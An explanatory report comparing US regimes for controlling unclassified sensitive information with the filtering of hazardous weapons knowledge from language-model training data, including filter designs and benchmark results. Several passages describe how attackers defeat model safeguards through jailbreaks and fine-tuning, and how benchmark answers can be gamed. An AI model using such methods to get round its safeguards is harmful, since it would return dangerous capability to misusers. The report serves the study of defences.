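# Lessons from controlled unclassified information regimes for filtering hazardous knowledge from AI training data

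## What controlled unclassified information and training data filters are

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a US law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits federal agencies to protect. It includes tax records, police case files, trade secrets that companies give to regulators, and security assessments of chemical plants and power grids. A training data filter is a procedure that removes unwanted text from a dataset before a developer trains a language model on it. Some developers now use these filters to keep their models from learning about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

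The two practices developed separately, but both require people to pick out a small amount of hazardous material from a much larger amount of ordinary material, much of which looks similar. Missing hazardous material and wrongly flagging ordinary material both cause harm. The US government has worked on this problem for about half a century, producing many audits, rewritten definitions and abandoned labels, while AI developers have worked on it for a few years. How much developers can learn from the government's record depends on how similar the two tasks are.

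### Classified and unclassified information

The United States classifies information whose release would harm its national defence or foreign relations. Officials choose among three levels according to the expected harm to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret (Information Security Oversight Office, *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States*, 2025). The office, part of the National Archives, oversees both classification and CUI. Successive presidents have set detailed rules for using the three levels. The governing order names the officials who may classify, lists the permitted subjects, limits how long secrecy lasts and lets people who hold a document challenge its classification (Relyea, *Security Classified and Controlled Information*, 2008).

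Everything else is unclassified, and the public has a claim to much of it. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets people request agency records, subject to nine exemptions. Yet plenty of unclassified information can do harm if it circulates freely, by exposing a patient, a police informant or a weakness in a building. Classification suits such material badly because most of it has nothing to do with national defence, and some of it has to reach people without a security clearance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified" and Other Federal Security Controls* (2004), the State Department told embassies in the 1990s that an unclassified label would keep classified material to a minimum and let them pass sensitive information to locally hired staff.

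Some people rejected any middle tier between classified and open information. A 1985 Reagan directive, still in force when the Congressional Research Service wrote about it, made classification the proper way to restrict federally funded fundamental research at universities and left the rest open. Critics of the later labels wanted the same rule for all information. They argued that the labels let officials withhold information without the definitions, time limits and appeals that come with classification. Much in the history of the labels supports this objection.

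### From "sensitive" to "controlled"

Agencies were marking unclassified papers long before anyone settled what the markings meant. A House subcommittee's 1971 questionnaire turned up 58 control markings. Relyea recounts that agencies often cited no authority for them, or only a handbook or an internal order. Even the American Revolution Bicentennial Commission, which had no power to classify anything, had its own marking.

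The phrase "sensitive but unclassified" (SBU) came from presidential directives on communications security. A 1977 directive told agencies to protect unclassified messages that an adversary might find useful, but gave no further detail. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), usually cited as NSDD-145, extended protection to computer systems holding "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security. It also argued that items that are harmless in isolation can reveal secrets in aggregate, an argument that has outlasted the directive. The phrase itself was still undefined. A witness from the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out that it might cover flight safety data and monetary policy.

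Two years later, *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (Poindexter, 1986), issued by Reagan's national security adviser, defined such information as anything whose disclosure could adversely affect national security "or other Federal Government interests", including economic, agricultural and industrial ones. It is hard to think of a government file that this definition would clearly exclude. Each agency head was to decide what qualified.

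The backlash was partly about breadth and partly about who would be in charge. NSDD-145 had made the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, the national manager for the security of government computer systems. The privacy group EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* describes this as the background to the Act of the same name. In 1987 the White House withdrew Poindexter's policy, and Congress gave the job of writing standards for sensitive civilian systems to what is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress also defined "sensitive" information as unclassified information whose loss, misuse, alteration or unauthorised access could harm the national interest, federal programmes or personal privacy. This definition was hardly narrower, and agencies still decided for themselves what met it.

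Congress did set one limit by specifying that calling information sensitive gave an agency no authority to refuse a request under the Freedom of Information Act. The Congressional Research Service still found several agencies treating SBU as another name for whatever the Act allowed them to withhold.

The labels spread after the September 2001 attacks. In March 2002 the White House told agencies to review their holdings and withhold sensitive information wherever they had a sound legal basis. The previous administration had urged release unless harm was foreseeable. That November Congress required the president to set procedures for identifying and safeguarding sensitive homeland security information. The Department of Homeland Security took over much of the work but had still issued no guidance four years later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sensitive But Unclassified"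 Information and Other Controls* (2006). In December 2005, when agencies were using about 56 labels, President George W. Bush ordered them to standardise. The first joint proposal from the Justice and Homeland Security departments was reportedly sent back for lack of substance. A 2009 count, cited in the Center for Effective Government's *New Executive Order Reforms Controlled Unclassified Information*, found more than 100 categories, many without a clear public definition.

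The present system dates from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13556* (2010), which called the earlier arrangements an "inefficient, confusing patchwork". Under the order, agencies may restrict unclassified information only through approved categories, and each category must be based on a law, regulation or government-wide policy. If officials have significant doubt about whether information belongs in a category, they must leave it out. The National Archives lists the categories in a public CUI Registry, which it opened on 4 November 2011, according to the National Coalition for History. The full regulation, *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), did not appear until September 2016 and is usually cited by its place in the Code of Federal Regulations, 32 CFR 2002. Putting it into practice has taken longer still, and in September 2026 the oversight office again listed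 for agencies what their programmes must contain.

### One document's path through the system

The CUI regulation covers only information that the government, or someone acting for it, creates or possesses. An agency inspector's report on how well an industrial site could withstand an attack enters the CUI system because an agency created it. The regulation would not cover the same assessment, however dangerous its contents, if the site's owner had written it for private use and kept it on the company's computers.

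The next step is designation, the decision that the report falls under a control. The inspector compares its contents with the categories in the Registry. The agency can control the report only if a legal text requires or specifically permits protection. Its own judgment that the report is risky is not enough, nor is its general authority to manage its affairs. The category also determines how strictly everyone must handle the report. A report is "CUI Basic" if the underlying law prescribes no particular safeguards, in which case a uniform set of default rules applies. If the law does prescribe safeguards, the report is "CUI Specified" and the agency follows those.

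The inspector then marks the report. A banner on the pages reads "CUI" or "CONTROLLED", with the category added for CUI Specified, and the first page identifies the responsible agency. The inspector may also mark each portion of the text to show which paragraphs are controlled. The report should also give a date or event that ends the control. The 2016 regulation called for one "where feasible", but the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-07* (2026) lists it as mandatory.

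A marking only records the designation, so anyone holding the report must protect it even if the inspector forgets to mark it. Marking a report that does not qualify can count as misuse of CUI, and agencies may never use the label to hide illegality, incompetence or embarrassment.

A holder may share CUI only if access serves a lawful government purpose, meaning any activity that the government authorises or recognises as within its legal authority. This test is broader than need to know, the rule that a person may see information only if a specific task requires it. The inspector could send the report to a state police force or a contractor, normally under a written agreement. A recipient who paraphrases the report in a new document is still handling CUI. If a journalist requests the report, the agency must decide whether to release it under the Freedom of Information Act, regardless of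 its marking.

The path ends with decontrol, the formal removal of the control. This can happen when the law no longer requires protection, when the date on the first page arrives, or when the agency decides to publish. An official or contractor who holds the report may also ask for decontrol. Decontrol lifts the handling rules, but publication requires a separate decision. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, unauthorised disclosure does not remove the control, so officials may have to keep protecting a leaked report that anyone can read online. By then, companies may also have collected a copy in the text they use to train language models.

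### Pretraining and the case for filtering

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a vast body of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from those before it. After every batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more likely. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used 550 billion tokens to train models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

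A model trained this way stores most of what it learns across its parameters, as facts, associations and procedures that it can restate in new words and combine. It can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word, particularly one that occurred many times in the training data, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes deleting duplicate text before training for that reason. Because the model does not keep the documents themselves, nobody can remove one after training as they could pull a page from a file.

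Developers usually try to prevent misuse after pretraining by teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that adversaries can easily get around such measures. They can write a prompt that defeats the refusals, known as a jailbreak, or remove the refusals through fine-tuning, a short further round of training. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that likens the effect of fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact. They also report that attackers can consistently undo existing tamper-resistant safeguards within several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

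This matters most for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Its developer cannot monitor how people use it or recall the copies. Developers could instead try to erase the knowledge after training, but with existing methods it is hard to remove harmful content completely without damaging the model's other abilities, according to *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study from the AI company Anthropic (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025).

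The alternative is to keep the model from learning the material at all. EleutherAI, a research group that took part in the O'Brien study, reasons in *Deep Ignorance* that even a model that never refuses is unlikely to help with a weapon it knows nothing about. Chen and colleagues used a small language model as a classifier to score every document for harmfulness. They dropped documents that scored above a chosen threshold and pretrained a new model from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold catches more hazardous text but also discards more ordinary chemistry and biology. Both teams' filtered models scored lower on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, without significant losses on most general tests.

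Filtering cannot be the only safeguard, because O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use hazardous text that a user pastes in or a search tool fetches. Much science has both good and bad uses, and Chen and colleagues leave open how precisely anyone can target the harmful part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

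Developers are adopting filtering anyway. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among those that filter pretraining data. Companies disclose little about their methods. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), EleutherAI's Stella Biderman calls them "incredibly secretive", though OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for an open-weight model. What developers filter also varies. Beam's developers removed sexual content and some personal data, and left detection tailored to individual harms for later.

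### How far the comparison goes

An agency controls documents that it holds, so if it withholds an inspector's report, most people have no other way to read it. A developer mostly filters text that stays public, such as journal articles and web pages that anyone with a search engine can find. Filtering therefore affects what one model learns but cannot keep the information secret.

Whether filtering is worth doing depends on how much a model helps people beyond the text that already exists, by finding the relevant parts, explaining them and answering follow-up questions. That help may be large for the people Chen and colleagues worry about, who have only basic technical training. It is probably small for an expert who already knows the literature. For this reason, lessons from CUI about keeping secrets apply poorly to filtering, while lessons about sorting harmful from harmless material are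 more likely to apply.

But even the sorting differs. The inspector knows what the report is for and can label it on the day of writing. Web text comes unlabeled, in collections that O'Brien and colleagues put at hundreds of millions of documents or more, so software has to designate it. *Beyond Data Filtering* identifies getting good labels at that scale as the critical difficulty. The developer also doesn't need a statute to authorize its categories and doesn't have to explain to an author why it discarded an article.

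Designation and filtering can go wrong in similar ways. Overdesignation means controlling information that does not meet the test, or controlling it too tightly. It resembles a filter's false positive, which is harmless text that the filter removes. A false negative is hazardous text that the filter keeps, much like a sensitive report that nobody designated. Portion marking spares the harmless paragraphs of a controlled report, and Rathi and Radford similarly filter individual tokens to spare the harmless parts of a document.

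Both practices can be broken into the same six steps, from the first definition to the last correction.

| Step | Federal agency | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Defining | Rests each category on a law, regulation or government-wide policy | Writes its own account of what counts as hazardous |
| Labelling | Has an official designate and mark the document | Runs a keyword list or classifier over the text |
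| Withholding | Keeps the document from people with no lawful government purpose | Leaves the text out of pretraining |
| Granting access | Shares the document, usually under an agreement | Chooses who may use the model and whether anyone may download it |
| Enforcing | Inspects its own programme every year and investigates misuse | Tests the trained model for the knowledge it tried to remove |
| Correcting | Hears challenges and decontrols | Changes the filter and trains again |

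## How chemical and infrastructure information is designated as sensitive

Officials can control an unclassified document only if it fits an approved category, so the category definitions determine what the government protects. Four categories cover the security of chemical plants, energy systems and transport: Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI), Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII), Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) and Sensitive Security Information (SSI). CVI and PCII depend mainly on where a document came from, while CEII and SSI depend more on what it contains. AI developers can copy only the tests based on content, because web text seldom comes with a record of its origin.

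### Tests based on a document's origin

The Department of Homeland Security created CVI in 2007 for its security programme for high-risk chemical facilities. The programme's legal authority lapsed in 2023. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024) defines CVI largely by listing types of document, including the vulnerability assessments and security plans that facilities prepare for the programme, the department's letters about them, inspection and audit papers, and the data the department uses to decide whether a facility is high-risk. For most entries, nobody has to judge whether a particular page would help an attacker. A final entry lets the secretary add other information developed for chemical facility security if it is similar to the other entries.

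Under the programme's exclusions, the same fact can be controlled in one document but not in another, depending on where it came from. The programme's manual, *Safeguarding Information Designated as Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* (2008), from the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the example of an inventory record that a company keeps for business reasons and that states how much of a listed chemical it holds. The record is not CVI, even if the company later copies the figures into a vulnerability assessment that is. With few exceptions, papers that a facility wrote before the department found it to be high-risk are not CVI either. Information that a company prepares under other laws, such as declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, is also excluded. An authorised user who finds a fact from a CVI document in an open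 source may use it without any marking.

PCII also depends on origin, but the owner of the information chooses whether to seek protection. Congress created the regime in 2002 to encourage companies to tell the government about weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2006) requires that the information concern the security of such infrastructure and not be "customarily in the public domain". The owner must submit it to CISA voluntarily, ask for protection and sign a statement that it is not customarily public. CISA treats the submission as PCII from the day it arrives and later checks whether it qualifies.

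Unless the submitter agrees, agencies may not use Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) for unrelated regulation, and nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit. PCII status exists partly to encourage companies to share information, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous a document is.

The rule's definition of the public domain is also odd. It covers information that people lawfully, properly and regularly disclose to the public, but expressly excludes information about system, facility or operational security. Read literally, the rule could let a company obtain protection for a security detail that anyone can look up. This has little practical effect on public text, because information qualifies only if someone has submitted it to CISA.

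### Tests based on a document's contents

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission and gas pipelines, set up a special procedure for energy infrastructure information in FERC's *Critical Energy Infrastructure Information* (2003), citing the September 2001 attacks. The current test, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020), begins with "specific engineering, vulnerability, or detailed design information" about existing or proposed critical infrastructure. The information must then meet four conditions:

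1. It gives details about the production, generation, transport, transmission or distribution of energy.
2. It could be useful to someone planning an attack on critical infrastructure.
3. The Freedom of Information Act does not require its release.
4. It does more than give the infrastructure's general location.

A system or asset is "critical" if losing it would harm security, the economy, or public health or safety. In 2016 FERC amended the rule to carry out the FAST Act, a 2015 law that separately protected information about the bulk-power system, the large-scale network of power stations and transmission lines. The Energy Department also applies FERC's criteria, and its own rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) excludes local electricity distribution facilities from one of the underlying definitions.

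A company that wants CEII treatment must explain how each portion of the material meets the definition, label the pages, say how long the protection should last and, where practicable, file a public version with the sensitive parts removed. FERC keeps the full version non-public in the meantime, but it designates nothing as CEII until an official has evaluated the contents. A designation lasts no more than five years unless FERC renews it.

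SSI is the broadest of the four. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (2023) defines it as information obtained or developed in security activities, including research, whose release the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has determined would harm transport security, reveal trade secrets or invade privacy without justification. The regulation lists sixteen categories, including security plans, vulnerability assessments, threat information, screening procedures and training materials.

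Some categories of Sensitive Security Information (SSI) are precise. TSA waits 12 months before releasing the name of an airport where its inspectors found a violation, and it never releases the specific gate. Other categories are broader and cover information that isn't tied to one place, such as performance specifications for equipment that detects weapons and explosives, and the results of transport research that the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Transportation funds or approves. The last category is anything else that TSA determines to be SSI.

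### A textbook page, a site plan and a vulnerability assessment

Suppose an official has three documents: a textbook page on the properties and industrial uses of a hazardous chemical, a detailed plan of a site, and an assessment of how well that site could withstand an attack. The site is a chemical plant if the official is applying the CVI rules, a gas pipeline installation under CEII, and a seaport under SSI. Under PCII, it could be any of the three.

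| Regime | Textbook page | Site plan | Vulnerability assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVI | Not covered | Covered inside a security plan written for the programme; the company's older business copy is not | Covered if the facility prepared it for the programme |
| PCII | Not covered | Covered if the owner volunteers it and it is not customarily public | Covered on the same terms |
| CEII | Not covered | Covered if it gives design details useful to an attacker; a map of the general location is not | Covered once FERC holds and designates it |
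| SSI | Not covered | Covered as part of a security plan that federal law requires | Covered if a federal department directed, funded, approved or holds it |

The textbook page fails every test because nobody wrote it for a federal security programme, it describes no particular infrastructure, and any library can lend it. The site plan is the hardest of the three to sort. An official has to know who drew it, why, and how much detail it gives, and two identical copies can be designated differently.

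### How far the regimes reach into general knowledge

These results suggest that the regimes protect details about individual facilities but do not restrict general chemistry. CISA's rules for reusing CVI support this interpretation. An analyst who paraphrases CVI must handle the new text as CVI if it could reveal both the source, for example by naming the facility, and information related to its vulnerabilities. When the department issues public warnings based on CVI, it removes anything that exposes weaknesses in identifiable infrastructure, along with business secrets and details about the submitter. It can publish the general advice that remains.

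JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reached a similar view of the wider CUI system after the National Science Foundation asked it whether the CUI categories could help identify sensitive science. *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), JASON's report, found that, except for information under export controls, agencies generally designate technical information as CUI because it is proprietary or concerns physical security.

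SSI is a second exception, at least as defined. Its definition covers a report on how well a type of detector performs, even if the report mentions no airport, and it might also cover a chemical finding from government-funded research on explosives detection. The open-ended final categories of CVI and SSI give officials more discretion, although the CVI category still requires a link to the security of chemical facilities.

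The claim therefore holds for CVI and CEII, and largely for PCII, though PCII's definition also covers computer systems and procedures. It must be qualified for SSI, because SSI protects some general technical knowledge about security equipment. None of the four regimes treats a chemical's properties, synthesis or toxicity as sensitive in itself.

### Why general science stays outside

This boundary dates from a Cold War policy choice. In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson of Cornell University concluded in 1982 that, compared with other channels, open scientific communication posed no material danger of near-term military consequences. But the panel also described a small "gray area" of university research that called for limited restrictions short of classification.

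The 1985 Reagan directive on university research, National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), left almost no room for that middle tier. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, in contrast to proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. The products of this research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". The government could restrict unclassified, federally funded work only where a statute provided for it. JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) reports that the Bush administration reaffirmed the policy in 2001 and the Defense Department did so in 2010. Much of the wording is now in the federal procurement rules.

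The 2019 study examined whether CUI could serve as the missing middle tier. The National Science Foundation had asked JASON whether some research needed more control because other countries, particularly China, were taking advantage of American openness. JASON found that universities could manage CUI where a specific law already defined the protected material, as with medical, student and census records, but called the system "ill-suited" to fundamental research. None of the 125 categories then in the CUI Registry dealt directly with the conduct of academic research, and the entry for export-controlled research was so vague that JASON expected it to cause unnecessary restrictions. JASON advised keeping "high walls", meaning classification, around narrow areas and discouraging new CUI categories for anything else.

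By 2024 JASON had softened this position somewhat. It accepted formal controls, possibly including CUI-like ones, for projects whose results would have a "significant, direct, and predictable impact on national security". It still found no Registry category that would help identify such projects, and it advised against a fixed list of sensitive fields because projects in the same sub-field can carry very different risks. A precise clock, for example, becomes a security concern only if it is also small and uses little power. The Energy Department keeps such a list for its laboratories, and JASON noticed that a project could attract or avoid extra controls depending on whether it was described as robotics or artificial intelligence.

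JASON also objected to the cost of controls, estimating from University of Oklahoma figures that security could roughly double the cost of a research programme with a budget of $1 million to $3 million a year. Secrecy can also delay useful discoveries. Research towards invisibility cloaks never produced a full-size cloak, but it contributed to the antennas in 5G phones. CUI rules bind private researchers only through contracts, so identical work in the same laboratory would not be covered if a charity paid for it.

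JASON's cost estimates are little guide to what a filter would cost, because leaving a paper out of a training dataset does not close a seminar or require a secure building. JASON's point about sorting applies more strongly to filtering, because a filter that removes a whole sub-field will discard many harmless papers along with the few hazardous ones.

Export controls come closest to regulating technical knowledge itself. They cover information needed to develop, produce or even use a listed product, and a researcher can export it illegally by explaining it to a foreign colleague inside the United States. But both the Commerce Department's rules for commercial and dual-use goods and the State Department's rules for arms exempt fundamental research if the researchers have accepted no restrictions on publishing it. Both also generally exempt information that is already public. Under the Commerce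 rules, information counts as published once people can obtain it without restrictions on sharing it further. Nearly everything in a dataset of web pages and open journals meets that definition, so a developer who removed only export-controlled information would remove almost none of the data.

The exemptions do not prove that published chemistry is safe to train a model on. NSDD-189 weighed the benefits of open science against the risk that a rival state would learn from it. It did not address the risk that a person with little training could ask a language model questions, and there was no reason for it to define which parts of the open literature would help such a person most.

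### *Milner* and the turn to specific statutes

Agencies once had a more flexible way to withhold hazardous information. Exemption 2 of the Freedom of Information Act covers records related solely to an agency's internal personnel rules and practices, but lower courts had for decades stretched it to cover records whose release might help someone break the law. Agencies lost that flexibility in a case that began when the Navy cited the exemption to refuse Glen Milner's request for maps and data on the minimum distances it keeps between stored explosives and other things.

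On 7 March 2011 the Supreme Court rejected that reading by eight votes to one. It held that Exemption 2 protects only records about employee relations and human resources, according to SCOTUSblog's *Milner v. Department of the Navy*. The decision overturned thirty years of precedent, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner*, which also suggests alternatives for agencies to use.

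In *Milner v. Department of Navy*, the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged a strong security interest in withholding the data but pointed to other ways to do so. The Navy could classify the records, rely on another statute that exempted them, or show that they were law enforcement records whose release could endanger someone. If none of these worked, the government could ask Congress for a new law.

Congress soon passed a law that lets the Defense Department withhold "critical infrastructure security information". The U.S. Code's *Title 10 Armed Forces* defines this term to include vulnerability assessments, explosives safety information and "other site-specific information" about the security of installations. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that the military applied this label to the maps and never released them. Milner closed his case after receiving a few other documents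 and more than $75,000 in legal fees.

The Navy thus kept its maps from disclosure, but under a law that Congress had written for that kind of information. Statutes also exempt CVI, PCII and CEII from disclosure. An agency must still explain why a statute covers the records it withholds. The Defense Department later used the same law as the Navy to withhold records about its use of Google technology. *Court opinion issued Sept. 13, 2024* (Blutstein, 2024) reports that the judge could not decide whether the law applied because the department's supporting statement was too brief and general.

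### What a filter can borrow

Developers could use the CEII test as a starting point for filtering infrastructure documents. A classifier, or a person checking its work, could judge from the text whether it contains specific engineering, design or vulnerability information about an identifiable facility, whether it would help someone plan an attack, and whether it gives more than the facility's general location. Developers would have to drop the condition about the Freedom of Information Act because it concerns an agency's legal duties. Under the remaining criteria, the textbook page would stay in the training data and a detailed vulnerability assessment would be filtered out. Harder cases would remain, such as accident scenarios that the law makes available to the public.

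FERC's practice also suggests removing only the sensitive parts of a document rather than all of it. Companies file public versions from which someone who knows the facility has removed these parts. Developers could use the public versions to check that a filter keeps ordinary engineering text, but they could not obtain the full versions to test whether it removes the sensitive text.

The origin-based regimes are less useful for filtering because a filter cannot tell whether a facility wrote an assessment for a federal programme or a company volunteered it to CISA. A filter could search for markings, but it should treat a match as one signal among several and a reason to examine the text more closely. The CVI rule, for example, requires the full name of the category at the top of every page. A simple search for that name would also remove the public regulation that prescribes it and the CISA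 manual, which reproduces a complete CVI cover sheet. It would also miss any copy from which someone had removed the markings.

General chemistry has no equivalent of the CEII test, but the government does publish lists of substances and products. The Code of Federal Regulations names the "chemicals of interest" that could bring a facility into the chemical security programme, and the export rules list controlled goods. These lists cover the substances and products themselves, whereas a filter has to classify text about them. The name of a listed chemical may appear in a safety leaflet, a court judgment, a toxicology paper and hazardous instructions, and a filter that removed all four would produce three false positives.

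JASON's standard of a significant, direct and predictable impact could serve as a rough test for individual documents. It would keep a reviewer from removing a paper merely because its field sounds alarming. But JASON expected a researcher and a funding official to apply the standard to one proposal at a time, with expert knowledge of the project, while a developer has to turn it into instructions for software.

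A developer can exclude text from training data without a statute, but it then has no definition that outsiders have debated and a court can enforce. Because Congress had written the exemption down, Milner could show that the Navy had read it too broadly. A toxicologist who suspects that a filter has removed too much of the field's literature cannot check the filter against a written definition unless the developer publishes one.

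### Publishing the list of what to remove

If a developer publishes a detailed definition, the detail makes it easier to check but can also help a misuser. A precise list of the compounds, techniques and papers that experts chose to remove would show which parts of a large literature they consider most helpful for causing harm, whereas a broad category such as "information on chemical weapons" would not. The listed papers would still be available elsewhere, so the list would save a misuser much of the work of finding them.

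The government has handled the same problem in several ways. It publishes the names of the chemicals of interest so that companies can tell whether the rules might apply to them, but protects what each facility reports. Export control lists describe products in detail but, as JASON observed in 2024, do not state the sensitive applications that explain why particular features matter. In transport, some of the sorting rules are themselves withheld from the public. SSI includes the selection criteria for screening passengers and baggage. It also includes federal lists of the assets most vital to transport, even though many people may know about each asset individually.

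The harm from publishing a filter's list depends on what the list adds to these sources. A misuser would learn little from a keyword list that repeated the government's published chemicals. They would learn far more from a ranked list of flagged documents, because it would combine the filter designers' expert judgments with a search of the whole dataset. A developer could reasonably publish its categories, its general test and its measured error rates, and show the detailed terms and flagged documents only to outside reviewers who agree to keep them confidential. Scientists whose work the filter wrongly removed would then have to rely on those reviewers to notice the mistake.

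## How training data filters work and what they have achieved

Most of the public evidence on training data filters comes from three experiments. O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology text, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Rathi and Radford filtered medical text as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Each team trained models with and without a filter, and the filtered models performed worse on the chosen subject but only a little worse on others. But the models were small by current standards, and the experiments provide almost no evidence on chemistry alone or on infrastructure.

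### From keyword list to classifier

A filter needs examples of what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues took theirs from the makers of WMDP, who had collected 24,453 papers on biology relevant to weapons and 66,360 on general biology. The weapons-related papers are a proxy for hazardous knowledge, since they cover research with both good and bad uses and are fairly harmless on their own.

The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, to search 15,231 of these papers for scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. In a second pass, they used the model to remove terms unrelated to biological risk. They kept a term only if the weapons-related papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in the two collections. The final list has 6,178 terms.

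Software then searched each of the 410 million documents in the main pretraining dataset for these terms. It kept any document that contained fewer than two of them. The strictest version of the filter discarded the rest, about 34.5 million documents, or 8.42% of the total.

The list flagged 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set. It also flags much harmless text because it matches words regardless of their meaning. Llama classified only about 11% of roughly 75,000 flagged web documents as hazardous. If those classifications were correct, roughly nine in ten of the web documents that the strictest filter removed were false positives.

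A milder version of the filter sends flagged documents to a classifier for a second check. O'Brien and colleagues used ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that returns a probability instead of text. They trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Many of these were journal papers, which are unlike most web text, so the team used another model to rewrite some of them as articles, lectures and exams. They also added the web documents that Llama had labelled.

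The classifier reads a long document in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold. The team set this threshold at 0.0105, deliberately erring towards removing too much so that false negatives stayed low. With a threshold of 0.5, the same pipeline removed only 0.94% of the main pretraining documents.

The team used the two versions differently in the final stage of pretraining, when the model is trained on another 50 billion tokens with a higher share of academic text and worked questions. The keyword list alone removed 9.36% of the documents in this stage. Adding the classifier as a second step lowered the share to 4.96%.

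Removing this many documents also removes a lot of scientific text. In the final stage, the team replaced the removed documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text roughly constant. The filtered models also trained on a little of their data twice, so that every model trained on a total of 550 billion tokens. Without these steps, a filtered model might have done worse on biology simply because it had trained on less science.

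Even the version with the classifier removed some harmless documents, including a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of Covid, a news story about oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. It also removed translation exercises, possibly because the classifier was trained only on English text. O'Brien and colleagues think the filter's false positive rate is high, but they did not measure it on the real dataset because labelling enough documents would have been too much work.

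Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter, which used the classifier in both stages, needed only about 2.6 × 10²⁰ computing operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train the model. Llama models used about two-thirds of that to label and rewrite examples, which a developer does only once, however large the dataset is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high cost among the obstacles to filtering large datasets. This result suggests that computing power is a minor part of that cost, and that expert labelling and the loss of useful text are likelier to be the major parts.

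### What WMDP can and cannot measure

The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions with four possible answers each, so a model that guesses should score 25%. The questions test facts related to biological weapons, not whether a model could plan a project, read a laboratory image or help someone whose experiment has failed.

The test is also easy to game. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and that three language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown the answers without the questions. They removed the 405 questions that all three models got right this way, which left a harder version with 868 questions. In another version, the model rates how likely each answer is separately, so it cannot compare the four answers for clues.

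The results below are percentages of correct answers. MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects, and the last column averages it with three tests of reading and common sense.

| Filter | Harder multiple choice | Answers rated separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keyword list alone in both stages | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keyword list alone, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
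| Keyword list and classifier in both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models scored near chance when they had to rate each answer separately, but well above chance in the multiple-choice version, perhaps because they could find clues in the choices. To check whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were unfamiliar with the format, the team gave models extra practice with multiple-choice questions. Practice raised the filtered and unfiltered scores by about two points each, so the gap between them probably reflects knowledge the filtered models lack.

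The classifier let the filter keep many more documents and made almost no difference to the scores on hazardous knowledge. Removing those extra documents with the keyword list alone therefore added little safety, at least on this test. The apparent gain in general ability is less meaningful because nearly all of it comes from a single reading test, on which scores also moved by 8 to 10 points after the multiple-choice practice.

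None of these models had much specialist knowledge, even without filtering. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training the unfiltered model once it reached 50% on the original WMDP biology test, and spent the rest of their budget on filtering experiments. Their results show that a filter can keep a weak model from acquiring a modest amount of specialist knowledge.

### Later retraining and text supplied at run time

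The filtered models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. This was more than ten times as much as models that relied on the best existing safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it is still not a very large amount of training.

It also matters whether safeguards survive ordinary retraining, because companies routinely adapt models to their own documents. When the team trained the filtered models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the hazard, their hazardous knowledge did not increase. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous material.

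To test how well filtered models can use hazardous text supplied at run time, the team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented them from using the abstracts, so each method stops some attacks that the other does not. However, no combination that the team tried withstood attacks that used both further training and supplied text.

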